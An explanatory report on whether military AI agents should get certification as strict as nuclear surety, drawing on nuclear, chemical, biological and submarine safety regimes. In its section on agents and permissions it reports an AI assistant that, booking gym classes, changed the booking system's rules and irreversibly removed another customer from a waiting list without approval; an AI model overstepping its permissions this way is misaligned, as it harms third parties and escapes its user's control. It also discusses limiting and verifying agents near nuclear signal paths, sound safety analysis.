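# Deciding which military AI agents need certification as strict as that for nuclear weapons

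## What surety-grade certification is and what has to be decided

Nuclear surety is the US government's term for the combined safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons. Safety means preventing accidents, security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorized access, and control means enforcing the rule that only the President may order a weapon's use. The Department of Energy designs and builds the weapons. The Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025, holds them for most of their working lives and runs its own surety program, which certifies people, machines, software and whole units before they take part in nuclear operations and keeps checking them afterward. This process is stricter than any used for conventional munitions or ordinary software.

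AI agents raise the question of whether this kind of certification should extend beyond nuclear weapons. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, memory and a control loop that pursues an assigned goal by choosing its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, says such agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure. Their military uses include planning, targeting, writing code and defending networks, and the US Department of Defense's Agent Network project is developing them for battle management. Most of these uses could do only limited harm, but a few might do enough to make the comparison with nuclear weapons reasonable. Someone has to decide which uses, if any, those are.

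### The four standards

A footnote in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, records that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety. Insiders speak of the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. The formal requirements are in Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). Under its four standards the military must:

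1. Keep any weapon that a crew has jettisoned, or that is "involved in accidents or incidents," from "producing a nuclear yield."
2. Prevent the "deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching, or releasing" of a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority."
3. Prevent "inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching, or releasing" of a weapon "in all normal and credible abnormal environments."
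4. Prevent "unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, by physical or digital means," that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its "unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launching, or releasing."

Pre-arming means configuring the weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence toward detonation. An abnormal environment is a condition, such as a plane crash, fire or lightning strike, in which the weapon must stay safe but is not expected to stay fully reliable.

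The department defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that the event will not occur. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) also stops short of absolute assurance, but it requires two independent measures against every credible route to an accidental detonation, so that one still works if the other fails. The nuclear regime does not require proof of safety, although it does set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental detonation. A reader who thought surety meant proof of safety would conclude from that alone that no large AI model could ever qualify.

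The main change is in the fourth standard. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a directive that the 2024 instruction cancelled, required only measures to "ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons" and referred readers to the department's security policy. The new wording also covers someone who never comes near a weapon and acts through a data connection, firmware or a software update. However, the glossary still defines unauthorized access as close physical proximity, so the standard's coverage of digital threats depends mostly on the words "unauthorized actions."

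The changed standards have also been slow to take effect, because the department must first publish implementing rules and the services must revise theirs. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries as late as July 2026, still showed the May 2021 version of the main surety manual, which contains the old fourth standard.

### What the military certifies, and how

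The Department of Defense instruction lists six things that need certification before nuclear operations: procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations. Certifying them means determining that they can safely perform their assigned nuclear functions. The list is unusually broad, so a weapon system with good software still cannot enter service if the crew lacks training or the base fails its inspection.

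The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes how certification works. A program manager designs and tests the system and gathers the evidence. Independent analysts then check it against the safety criteria and make a recommendation, and the military department (Army, Navy or Air Force) either certifies the item or sends it back. A study group also examines the weapon system as a whole. Its members need long experience with nuclear weapons and cannot be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing that system. An under secretary of defense approves the resulting safety rules.

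After approval, any modification that could degrade surety requires a new certification. Inspectors visit units that store, assemble, maintain or transport weapons at least every 24 months, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Each weapon system also gets a full operational review at least every five years. At least two authorized people must normally be present during any operation with a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorized step.

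Even under this strict regime, when a system falls short of the standards, the study group may draft rules that let operations continue with an identified vulnerability. People outside the program must still have found and recorded the weakness, and a senior official must have accepted it. "Surety-grade certification" means the same combination for any technology: formal approval before use, based on independent verification and covering equipment, software, people, procedures and organizations, with repeated checks afterwards.

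Ordinary testing and network approval establish less than surety-grade certification does. Testers mostly check whether a system does its job under expected conditions. The Department of Defense handbook calls this reliability and distinguishes it from safety, which concerns how things fail. A thousand successful trials reveal little about what happens in a fire. To run on a military network, software needs an Authorization to Operate, which an official grants after a team has chosen, installed and assessed protective controls and the official has judged the system's security risk acceptable. A Department of Defense pamphlet for small businesses describes the process as "risk management, not risk elimination." The authorization covers only the system, and leaves the reliability of the crew and the fitness of the organization for others to assess. In *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*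 (2022), the department acknowledged that it had concentrated on obtaining authorizations and fallen short on monitoring afterwards. Its newer *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* adds automated dashboards and a watch officer who can disconnect a high-risk system.

### Agents, permissions and deployments

An ordinary chatbot produces text for a person to use or ignore. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an agent as a system that carries out actions over time, sometimes creating subtasks or further agents, after people set its goals, constraints and permissions. A permission is an action that the surrounding system lets an agent take, whether or not the agent's task calls for it.

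An AI agent can have permission to do more than its task requires. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that, and the assistant could not reverse it. Booking a class does not require power over other people's places in the queue. Probably nobody meant to grant the assistant that power, but the booking system accepted the change, and possible harm should be judged by what a system lets an agent do, whether or not anyone intended it.

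The case has trivial effects, but its structure is quite general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with other cyber agencies, lists "privilege risks" first among its five kinds of risk. The Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* includes over-privileged agents among the agencies' specific warnings.

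If the same assistant, running the same model, had only been able to read the timetable and submit a booking request, the other customer would have kept the place. Classification should therefore apply to the deployment, meaning one agent in one setting, with its tools, permissions, network access and human supervisors. A model that summarizes maintenance records and the same model with administrator rights over a command's network are two deployments that may need very different levels of assurance. The nuclear regime already takes a similar approach. It reviews the nuclear weapon system as a unit, which includes the weapon, means of delivery, support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel.

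Agents fit awkwardly into the regime's list of six items. An agent is software, which reviewers check once and then freeze until the next modification. But it also does work that the nuclear regime gives to people. The military screens those people for reliability, keeps evaluating them and has them work in pairs. A certifier would probably have to use parts of both approaches.

### Two ways to sort wrongly

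A tier is a class of deployments that must all meet the same level of assurance. Deciding which deployments need surety-grade certification means deciding where the top tier begins. An official can err by including too many deployments in that tier or too few.

If the top tier is too wide, the department spends money and scarce expertise on agents that could never do much damage, and useful systems reach the field late or not at all. Delay is already a problem under the much lighter network authorization process. *Operation Vulcan Logic*, a paper from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), calls that process opaque, resource-intensive and time-consuming, and points out that delay keeps forces on older systems that are often less secure. A wide tier can also be less cautious than a narrow one. Few people could meet the nuclear manual's requirements for experience and independence if they were adapted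 for AI agents, and if those few had to cover hundreds of deployments, the dangerous ones would get a less thorough review.

If the tier is too narrow, a deployment that could cause a catastrophe goes into service with only routine tests and a network authorization. It may work well for years, and that record will look like evidence that the lighter checks were enough.

Certification is worth its cost when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the full cost of certifying a deployment, including the military value lost to delay, *L* is the loss if the worst happens, and *d* is the amount by which certification lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification costs $50 million and cuts the chance of disaster over the system's service life from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Then *d* is 0.0009, and certification is worth its cost only if the loss would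 exceed about $56 billion. For an agent whose worst failure would cost $1 billion, the expected benefit of the same certification is only $900,000.

The figures are arbitrary, and not every loss can be measured in dollars. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows *d* before the examination, which is largely meant to find out how likely an agent is to fail. The official who sorts agents has to do so before then, using evidence that takes less work to gather. The possible loss is usually easier to estimate in advance than its probability, so there is good reason to sort by consequence first and to sort again whenever someone adds a permission that may change the possible loss.

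Program managers will complain about a tier that covers too many agents, because they feel its effects in every budget and schedule, but no one will complain about a tier that covers too few until there is an accident. An official who adjusts the boundary in response to complaints will therefore tend only to narrow the tier.

### Why nuclear weapons get special treatment

The Department of Defense instruction bases special protection for nuclear weapons on their "political and military importance, destructive power, and the potential consequences" of an incident or unauthorized act. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) repeats these grounds and adds the public perception of such an event. None of these grounds refers to nuclear physics itself, so some might also apply to an AI agent.

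Military importance is too broad a criterion for requiring surety-grade certification. It would also cover navigation satellites and fuel depots, which the United States does not run under nuclear surety. Importance is also a reason against strict certification, because the more a force depends on an agent, the more it suffers while the agent waits for approval. Political importance is a better criterion in some cases, though the underlying worry is about consequences. For example, a foreign government that found an American agent inside its networks in peacetime might well take the intrusion for a deliberate act of state.

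Destructive power as a reason for strict certification carries over only partly from nuclear weapons to AI agents. A warhead's power is built in, and its designers know roughly how large it is before anyone moves the weapon. An agent has only the power of the systems its permissions connect it to. This reason can therefore apply to one deployment of a model and not to another, and an administrator can make it apply in an afternoon by granting new permissions.

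The consequences of an incident or unauthorized act carry over best to AI agents. The Department of Energy defines an unauthorized act as any action that proper authority has not approved, whether deliberate or unintended, malevolent or innocent, and it includes cognitive errors. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut toward a legitimate goal fits this definition whether or not it "intended" harm. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon incident more narrowly, as an intentional act involving suspected adversary, criminal or terrorist activity. The counterpart would be an agent under the control of a foreign intelligence service.

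The scale of harm does not carry over from nuclear weapons to AI agents. Software does things that nobody authorized every day, and almost none of it warrants a two-year inspection cycle. The Department of Energy justifies its surety program by "potentially unacceptable consequences," and a nuclear detonation exceeds any threshold of harm an official might reasonably choose. Someone would still have to set that threshold for agents.

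## Where the nuclear weapons regime draws its own line

A bomber base holds trucks, tie-down straps, test meters, alarms and a great deal of software. Most of these items could never help set off a nuclear weapon, so the U.S. Air Force has written rules for deciding which ones need safety certification. The parent document, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), is an instruction that lists them. Manual 91-118 covers the design of whole weapon systems, and *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) reprints it with amendments. Manual 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended in 2022), covers software.

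### From human intent to critical function

A critical function is one that readies a nuclear weapon for use, such as prearming, launching or releasing. A critical signal is an action or message that helps activate such a function or safely disable it. Under manual 91-119, each program office must trace every critical signal from the human act that starts it to the function it activates. The office identifies every component in between, how each could affect the signal, and what protects the signal.

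For an aircraft with a guided nuclear bomb, the two manuals together give a path roughly like this:

1. An authorized person enters the code for the permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks unauthorized use.
2. A crew member gives prearm consent, a deliberate act that the crew can still reverse. Software registers the act, assembles a unique signal that its code may not contain in usable form beforehand, sends the signal to the weapon and overwrites its own copy.
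3. The crew releases the bomb, which takes an unlock command and a separate release command.
4. The bomb's guidance unit confirms that the bomb can reach its target. If it cannot, the unit must withhold this "navigation validation" signal, and the bomb cannot arm.
5. The bomb arms, so that a fuzing signal can now fire it.

Until the weapon is released, a single human action must be enough to withdraw consent. The software then sends, ahead of all other messages, a safing command that puts the weapon into a safe state. The rules are stricter for stopping than for proceeding, since the Air Force treats an undelivered safing command as a safety problem and an undelivered prearm signal as a reliability problem.

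Before the final release or launch signal, the software needs two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may then issue the signal automatically. So the regime allows automation on the path to a nuclear detonation, provided people have first expressed their intent.

### The two tests

A critical signal may pass through many processors, data buses and programs. Manual 91-119 counts a component as having an impact on the signal if it meets either of two tests. A component meets the interpretation test if it is designed with the ability to assign meaning to the signal. It meets the alteration test if it could change the signal in a way that wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the system from returning to a safe state. The alteration test does not apply when the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid.

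The manual's example is a component that converts a prearm signal, which readies a nuclear bomb, from one digital form to another. The component cannot interpret the data, and encryption or a similar mechanism protects the signal, so the component cannot meaningfully alter it. The component therefore has no safety impact on the signal, even though the signal passes through it.

An AI agent in the same position would be much harder to clear. Language models are built to interpret text, so one that receives a critical signal in plain text can interpret it. Encryption would keep the agent from reading or forging the signal, but the agent might still be able to block it. Blocking would matter little for a prearm signal but a great deal for a safing command, and the manual also classes as "nuclear critical" any software that can prevent a safing command from getting through. An agent with administrator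 rights over a network that carried safing commands would probably fall in this class even if it never decrypted a message.

### Three levels of verification

Software that falls inside the regime does not all get the same scrutiny. Manual 91-119 has three levels of verification.

| Level | What it checks | Who does it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | The software does what it should and nothing else, even if someone has tried to sabotage it | An independent organization with its own procedures and special security | Software that starts, impacts or validates a critical signal |
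| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | The software meets the nuclear safety requirements | An independent organization, which may borrow the developer's procedures | Software that carries targeting data inside the aircraft, supplies navigation data or tests critical components |
| Nuclear safety regression testing | A change elsewhere has not disturbed critical signals or safing commands | The developer, or another organization that the program office names | Updates to software that does not normally impact critical signals |

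Cross-check analysis differs from the other two levels mainly because the team is suspicious of the developer. The team looks for deliberate defects, whereas technical evaluators assume that defects are honest mistakes. It also guards its own tools and records against sabotage.

The standard for independence is strict at the two upper levels. The developer and verifier may not belong to the same company, and if both are government bodies, their lines of management may not meet below the head of a major command or agency. Members of the verification team must wait at least three years before joining the developer's team on the program. They may not tell the developer how they test. At the end, they rebuild the software and compare it, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered.

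Some of the rules for assigning software to a level would carry over well to AI agents. For example, a harmless component needs cross-check analysis if it shares unpartitioned memory with software that affects a critical signal, because a fault in one could corrupt the other. For an agent, the equivalent of shared memory would be a shared account or server.

Human involvement can also lower the required level. A component that helps secure the weapon system alongside people needs technical evaluation, but one that is solely responsible for security, with nobody able to intervene, needs the stricter cross-check analysis. (Neither needs the Air Force's review if the National Security Agency or another accepted agency has approved it.) This is a clear precedent for putting an autonomous deployment in a higher tier than a supervised one that does the same job.

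If an aircraft combines two independent navigation sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and inertial sensors, this redundancy means that neither source needs technical evaluation. But the software that merges them into one position would most likely need cross-check analysis, since a second source doesn't protect against errors in that software. Many military agents would likewise combine several feeds into a single picture for a commander.

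If the developer of the converter in the manual's example wrote its software specifically for the weapon system, the converter needs technical evaluation merely because it passes on a critical signal. Otherwise, later software updates may still need regression testing.

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which requirements apply and what level of verification a component needs. The program office supplies the signal analysis and chooses the verification organization, but the branch must approve the choice. Under the U.S. Air Force's parent instruction, the center also rules on any item that does not clearly fit a category, so program managers do not decide whether their own systems need certification.

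### What the manuals leave out

People use some of the excluded items within arm's reach of a weapon. Manual 91-118 requires no certification for general-purpose hand tools such as pliers, wrenches and screwdrivers. It also exempts multimeters, unless they connect directly to a nuclear weapon or to certified equipment. The manual exempts practice bombs and other training gear as well.

Ordinary truck tractors count as certified without a separate Air Force review if they meet current industry standards, remain unmodified and are used as intended. A unit can still add a radio, fire extinguisher or camper shell without needing a review. The safety branch must approve any change that could affect the brakes, steering or software.

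Manual 91-119 has similar exclusions for software that runs essential facility systems, meaning systems in a weapons building that directly affect the surety standards. A program office can leave such software out of the safety criteria and independent verification in any of three cases:

- It comes built into a commercial component, is the same in every copy, and nobody can modify it without the manufacturer's authorization.
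- It has been on the market for at least five years, under a commercial or common open-source license, and the facility uses it as its designers intended.
- Its failure could not compromise the surety standards, because other features of the design protect the facility.

The program office still has to describe the software and justify leaving it out. The five-year rule would be a poor guide for AI, because the manual lets the years accumulate across "different versions or releases." That suits a product that changes slowly, but a family of AI models first sold in 2023 would reach five years in 2028, even if the 2028 model shared little with the first except its name. The decision would then depend entirely on the office's required analysis of the software's suitability.

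The regime is just as selective about types of harm. The U.S. Air Force instruction leaves ordinary workplace and environmental hazards to other rules if they cannot cause a nuclear yield, disperse nuclear material, affect a weapon directly or change how the system meets the surety standards. For nuclear consequences, it adds three risk categories above the usual "high": very high, extreme and existential. The severity scale runs from a local release of plutonium to a full nuclear detonation.

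### What the numerical limits cover

The limits in manual 91-118 vary by a factor of a billion, depending on what could go wrong.

| Event | Probability must be below | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 10¹² | per missile over the system's lifetime |
| Unintended nuclear yield without the weapon's unique prearming, environmental or trajectory stimuli | 1 in 10⁹ | per weapon over the stockpile lifetime |
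| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion system | 1 in 10⁷ | per missile over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent prearm signal | 1 in 10⁶ | per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent release while the release system is locked | 1 in 10⁶ | per weapon station over the system's lifetime |
| Unintended nuclear yield in an abnormal environment, without the unique stimuli | 1 in 10⁶ | per weapon during exposure |
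| Arming and fuzing failure after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10⁴ | per prearmed weapon |
| Inadvertent release while the release system is unlocked | 1 in 10³ | per unlocking event |
| False navigation validation signal | 1 in 10³ | per missile |

The launch, prearming and release limits apply in normal environments. An unintended yield here means more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

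The units of these limits matter as much as the exponents. For a force of 400 missiles, the launch limit allows a total chance of at most 1 in 2.5 billion over the system's lifetime, while the ignition limit allows 1 in 25,000. The limit for an unlocked release system applies separately each time a crew unlocks it, so 20 unlockings at a single station could raise the permitted risk to about 2%.

Nearly all the limits apply to a critical function or a nuclear yield. One slightly broader limit requires designers to keep the chance of stray power or other messages reaching the weapon's interface below 1 in 10,000 per delivery vehicle over the system's lifetime. The manual says this is not a critical function and describes the limit as an additional safety measure. The trucks and handling gear around the weapon have no such limits. For the strength of their materials, the 2023 memorandum requires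 a safety factor of 3, an ordinary engineering margin.

Engineers cannot confirm a limit of 1 in 10¹² by testing, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about three trillion missile lifetimes without a failure. They have to calculate it, and they can reach such a small number only by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate barriers. Two barriers that each fail once in a million lifetimes give 1 in 10¹² if their failures are independent, but the calculation is invalid if one fault can defeat both. Any comparable limit for an AI agent would also have to rest on barriers outside the model, because no feasible number of test runs could establish it for the model alone.

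### Self-modifying code and machine learning

Manual 91-119 does not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, though a new edition may. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 specialists met for three days to rewrite the manual, partly to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) includes a photograph of the meeting from June 4, 2025, and says the new edition was expected later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the August 2022 text.

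Several rules in that text would nonetheless keep today's AI models out of any component that impacts a critical signal:

- Software must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another application. A model that stays fixed after training might comply. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts, or patches other programs, would not.
- Verifiers must be able to read and audit the source code. The manual's definition of software includes parameters and data files that affect what a weapon system does, so a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would presumably count. Nobody can audit billions of weights the way an engineer audits code.
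- Software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands may not use random execution. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, although developers can switch this off.
- A general-purpose computer may not serve in a component that impacts critical signals.

A program office can request a deviation from any of these rules. Without a deviation, the rules amount to a ban, though they were probably written to guard against memory faults and saboteurs.

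The manual accepts automatically generated code if verifiers can understand it and it meets the same requirements as any other code. It does not require certification for compilers, the tools that turn source code into a running program, although developers must buy them without letting the seller learn of the nuclear use. A coding agent could probably contribute to nuclear software on similar terms, with verifiers strictly examining the code it wrote rather than the agent itself.

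The manual also has a workable arrangement for software that changes often. Developers may not use continuous delivery (frequent, automated releases) for nuclear critical software, but they may use it for the rest of the system if they separate the two parts. The critical part can send status reports over a one-way link, but it may not accept data or commands from the frequently updated part. Independent verifiers review the separation once, automated regression tests run with every release, and the safety branch can require further checks if many small changes accumulate. An AI agent could run on the receiving side of such a link, where it could read a weapon system's status but have no means to command the system.

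### Mission planning software

If the rules keep AI agents off the critical signal path, their most likely place in nuclear operations is just before the path begins. Once targeting data is in the aircraft, the software manual, 91-119, protects it as a critical signal and requires technical evaluation of the components that carry it. But the mission planning software that helps people prepare the data needs no nuclear safety certification. The stated reason is that an operator establishes human intent by entering the data into the weapon system. Under this rule, the critical signal path starts when the operator enters the data.

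Suppose an AI agent composes the plan. It reads the intelligence, selects the aim points, works out the route and produces a finished file, which the operator loads. The wording of the exclusion still applies to this case, but it is less clear that the reasoning does.

The first argument for keeping the exclusion is that the agent cannot enter a permissive action link code, give prearm consent or release a bomb. A bad plan has no effect until several people act on it, and those people may also have another source for the target. The U.S. Air Force instruction refers to targeting data that arrives through national command channels, which the weapon system treats as valid on receipt. If that data identifies the target, the crew can compare it with the agent's plan and reject a plan that differs. And if the Air Force began to certify whatever shapes an operator's decision, it would be hard to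 stop at planning software, because maps, weather forecasts and intelligence databases shape the decision too. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials also insist that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use.

The manual's own logic can be used to argue against this. It defines human intent as an authorized person's *action*, which can satisfy the definition even if the person doesn't understand the data. An operator who loads a long file without being able to check it does much the same job as the signal converter, which passes on a message it cannot interpret. The agent was the last participant to give the data any meaning, and it could have altered the data without the receiver detecting the change. If the path began one step earlier, the agent would meet both tests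 and need cross-check analysis.

Later safeguards would not catch the mistake either. Navigation validation confirms that a bomb will reach the target in its memory, so a wrong target would also pass. None of the numerical limits covers a mistaken choice of target. A second crew member helps less than usual, because two people who rely on the same faulty plan will tend to make the same error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects AI in nuclear decision-support tools and lists automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and model hallucinations among the hazards. The U.S. Air Force instruction does class the targeting of ground-launched weapons as critical, and the planning exclusion covers only aircraft.

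The two sides disagree mainly about whether the operator can still check the data, which will vary by deployment. The Air Force can leave a compiler uncertified because independent verifiers examine the program it produces. By contrast, only the operator checks what planning software produces, so excluding that software from certification is only as reliable as the operator's check.

For a nuclear sortie, the exclusion is probably still sound for the target's identity, provided that an order from outside the planning system names the target and someone actually compares the plan with that order. It is weaker for the parts of a plan that no order specifies, such as the route. A sensible revision would keep the planning agent uncertified and make the comparison compulsory. A small program could compare the coordinates in the plan with those in the order and, unlike the planning agent, would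 be short enough for cross-check analysis. Manual 91-119 recommends a similar design elsewhere, in which a simple device with a single job sits between a complicated processor and a critical function, so that designers have less to prove about the processor.

The exclusion is a much weaker precedent for conventional strikes, because an agent may nominate the targets itself and the officer who approves its list may have no separate order to compare it with.

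## How strict certification was extended to chemical agents, biological agents and submarines

The Air Force decides what needs nuclear certification by tracing the signals that could ready a weapon for use. The US military also has strict certification regimes for nerve agents and submarine hulls. Because these carry no such signals, the military had to find other ways to decide where strict treatment begins.

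### Chemical surety

Chemical surety applies the idea of nuclear surety to chemical weapons and the agents in them. *Healthcare and the Chemical Surety Mission*, Gum's chapter in an Army medical textbook, lists the aims of chemical surety as safety, security and reliability, pursued "without degrading operational performance." The U.S. Army's *Chemical Surety* (2008), an edition of Army Regulation 50-6, requires a two-person rule, continuing reliability checks and inspections, as the nuclear regime does. It also allows a commander to accept someone already certified under another military reliability program.

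The program's origin is poorly documented. It existed by July 1980, when Army scientists wrote a position paper on how much chemical agent should count as "surety material." Two accidents probably helped to prompt it, though this is an inference. Thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, and in 1969, according to the Modern War Institute, a leak on Okinawa sickened more than twenty American soldiers. Congress passed a law on chemical weapons in November 1969.

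The Army uses a list and an amount to define what the program covers. The list is Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes nerve agents such as sarin and VX, mustard agents, lewisites and some precursors. The newest edition of the U.S. Army's *Chemical Surety* (2022) also covers "non-traditional agents" that an assistant secretary of defense names in a memorandum, so officials can add a new hazard without rewriting the regulation.

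The Department of Defense's *Security Standards for Safeguarding DoD Chemical Agents* (2020) exempts up to 20 milligrams of sarin-type agent in solution, 10 of VX-type, 100 of mustard and 50 of lewisite. Laboratories working with these amounts do not need the program's security measures or reliability screening. They still need ordinary safety procedures, and the department warns against inferring that exempt amounts are "safe."

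Kellogg's *Rationale for Definition of Dilute Chemical Agents* (2018) explains how the Army justifies these numbers. The 1980 position paper looked for amounts that could not reasonably be expected to cause a death or serious incident "that could not be readily caused by other means." For sarin, Kellogg started from an official exposure guideline of 0.087 milligrams per cubic meter over ten minutes, below which people would suffer only minor, passing effects. If all 20 milligrams evaporated, the concentration would be below the guideline in any space larger than 230 cubic meters, roughly the volume of a three-bedroom apartment. To suffer more than minor effects, a victim would have to stay in a smaller closed space for several minutes.

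The VX limit is harder to justify. An exempt vial contains two to five times the dose that would kill half of the men exposed to it through the skin. Kellogg relied on the difficulty of getting the whole vial onto someone's bare skin, so the limit depends on a judgment about how likely that is, as well as on toxicity.

Kellogg mainly had to decide whether the limits should also cap concentration, as the 2008 regulation did. Kellogg concluded that they need not, because the harm a thief could do depends on the total amount stolen. Dilution only makes the theft harder, since the thief has to carry more liquid.

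Limits on total quantity are easy to get wrong, however. The 2008 regulation limited each container of dilute sarin-type agent to 20 milligrams, but it allowed a facility to hold almost eight liters of dilute solution and stay exempt. At the maximum concentration, that is nearly 800 containers holding a total of about 16 grams. The regulation also exempted up to 10 milliliters of undiluted sarin-type agent, more than 500 times the 20-milligram limit in the 2020 instruction, which has no separate allowance for undiluted agent. An exempt quantity is easy to measure, but officials still have to choose it, and the amount they choose can change by a factor of hundreds.

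### Biological surety and Tier 1

The Army began its biological surety program in 2001, the year someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. It ran the program on interim guidance until July 2008, when it issued Army Regulation 50-1. The program combines physical security, laboratory safety, personnel reliability and accounting for biological agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008) reported that aggressive or threatening behavior would bar a person from access, and that "arrogance, inflexibility, suspiciousness, hostility" could too. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whom the FBI suspected of the anthrax attacks, had kept laboratory access until the month the Army issued the regulation, despite allegations of erratic behavior.

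The U.S. Army's *Biological Surety* (2008) defines what it covers by a list of "select agents and toxins," the government's term for the pathogens and poisons it regulates most closely. A quantity limit would achieve little for a bacterium or virus, because a tiny sample can grow into a large one. Federal rules instead extend to genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

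By 2008 the federal list had grown to 79 agents. In 2010 President Obama ordered the health and agriculture departments to pick out a "Tier 1" subset with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Panel Selects Tier 1 Agents* (2011) reported that an expert panel had proposed 11, including anthrax, Ebola and botulinum toxin. The government settled on 13 in 2012. According to the encyclopedia article *Select Agent Program*, the criteria were:

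- the ability to cause mass casualties or devastating economic effects;
- communicability;
- a low infectious dose;
- a history of, or current interest in, use as a weapon.

Experts weigh these factors, and an agent does not have to meet all of them. Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person and botulinum toxin cannot, but both are in Tier 1. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) set new security requirements for laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents, including assessing people before they get access.

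The same reform shortened the overall list to 66 agents, as Wells, Grisham and Parker describe in *Trimming tiers* (2025). Officials made the rules stricter for the worst hazards while dropping others from the list. But Wells and colleagues also found no clearly defined public procedure for removing an agent from Tier 1. A top tier for AI agents could have the same problem if its designers write rules only for adding agents.

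Strict treatment also depends on knowing what is still dangerous. Military laboratories repeatedly shipped live anthrax without strict controls because they wrongly believed they had killed it. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, followed up on the 35 recommendations from the Army's 2015 investigation. An administrator would make a mistake similar to the laboratories' by believing that an AI agent had lost a permission when an old password still worked.

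### SUBSAFE

USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best account of the cause in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. That rate suggested the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes carrying the air needed to empty the ballast tanks.

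The Navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. It covers only the structures, systems and components that are critical to keeping water out or recovering from a flood, which the Navy maps in "boundary books" for its submarines. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE addresses the leak that began the accident and the failure to surface that ended it, but not everything in between. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, electrical hazards are outside it, even though an electrical failure helped to sink Thresher.

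Inside the boundary, SUBSAFE covers design, material, fabrication and testing. Certification requires "objective quality evidence," such as weld records and pressure tests, and without it the Navy cannot certify a component "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." The people who authorize, perform and certify any later work on a certified system must sign for it. At headquarters, the technical authority, the program manager and the safety office are independent of one another, and each can stop a certification until the others resolve its concern.

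Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in those 40 years. Submarine design and training also changed greatly, and Sullivan was speaking for the organization that ran the program, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to SUBSAFE. But the difference is large, and SUBSAFE is designed to prevent the kind of failure that destroyed Thresher.

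SUBSAFE nearly decayed in the 1980s. After audits and component failures raised concerns, a senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success," and staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy had set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985. When a strict regime works, accidents are rare, and people may conclude that they can relax it.

### From submarines to software

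The Navy has since adapted the SUBSAFE model for computer systems under the name CYBERSAFE. Stillions (2015), in *CYBERSAFE Team Conducts Initial Pilot at SPAWAR*, describes the first trial, in which auditors tested the process on one of the Navy's network systems. They practiced assigning the system a grade, choosing security controls, certifying it and monitoring it afterward. They found no major deficiencies in the process, although the program's director at SPAWAR acknowledged that "we may not have enough people yet."

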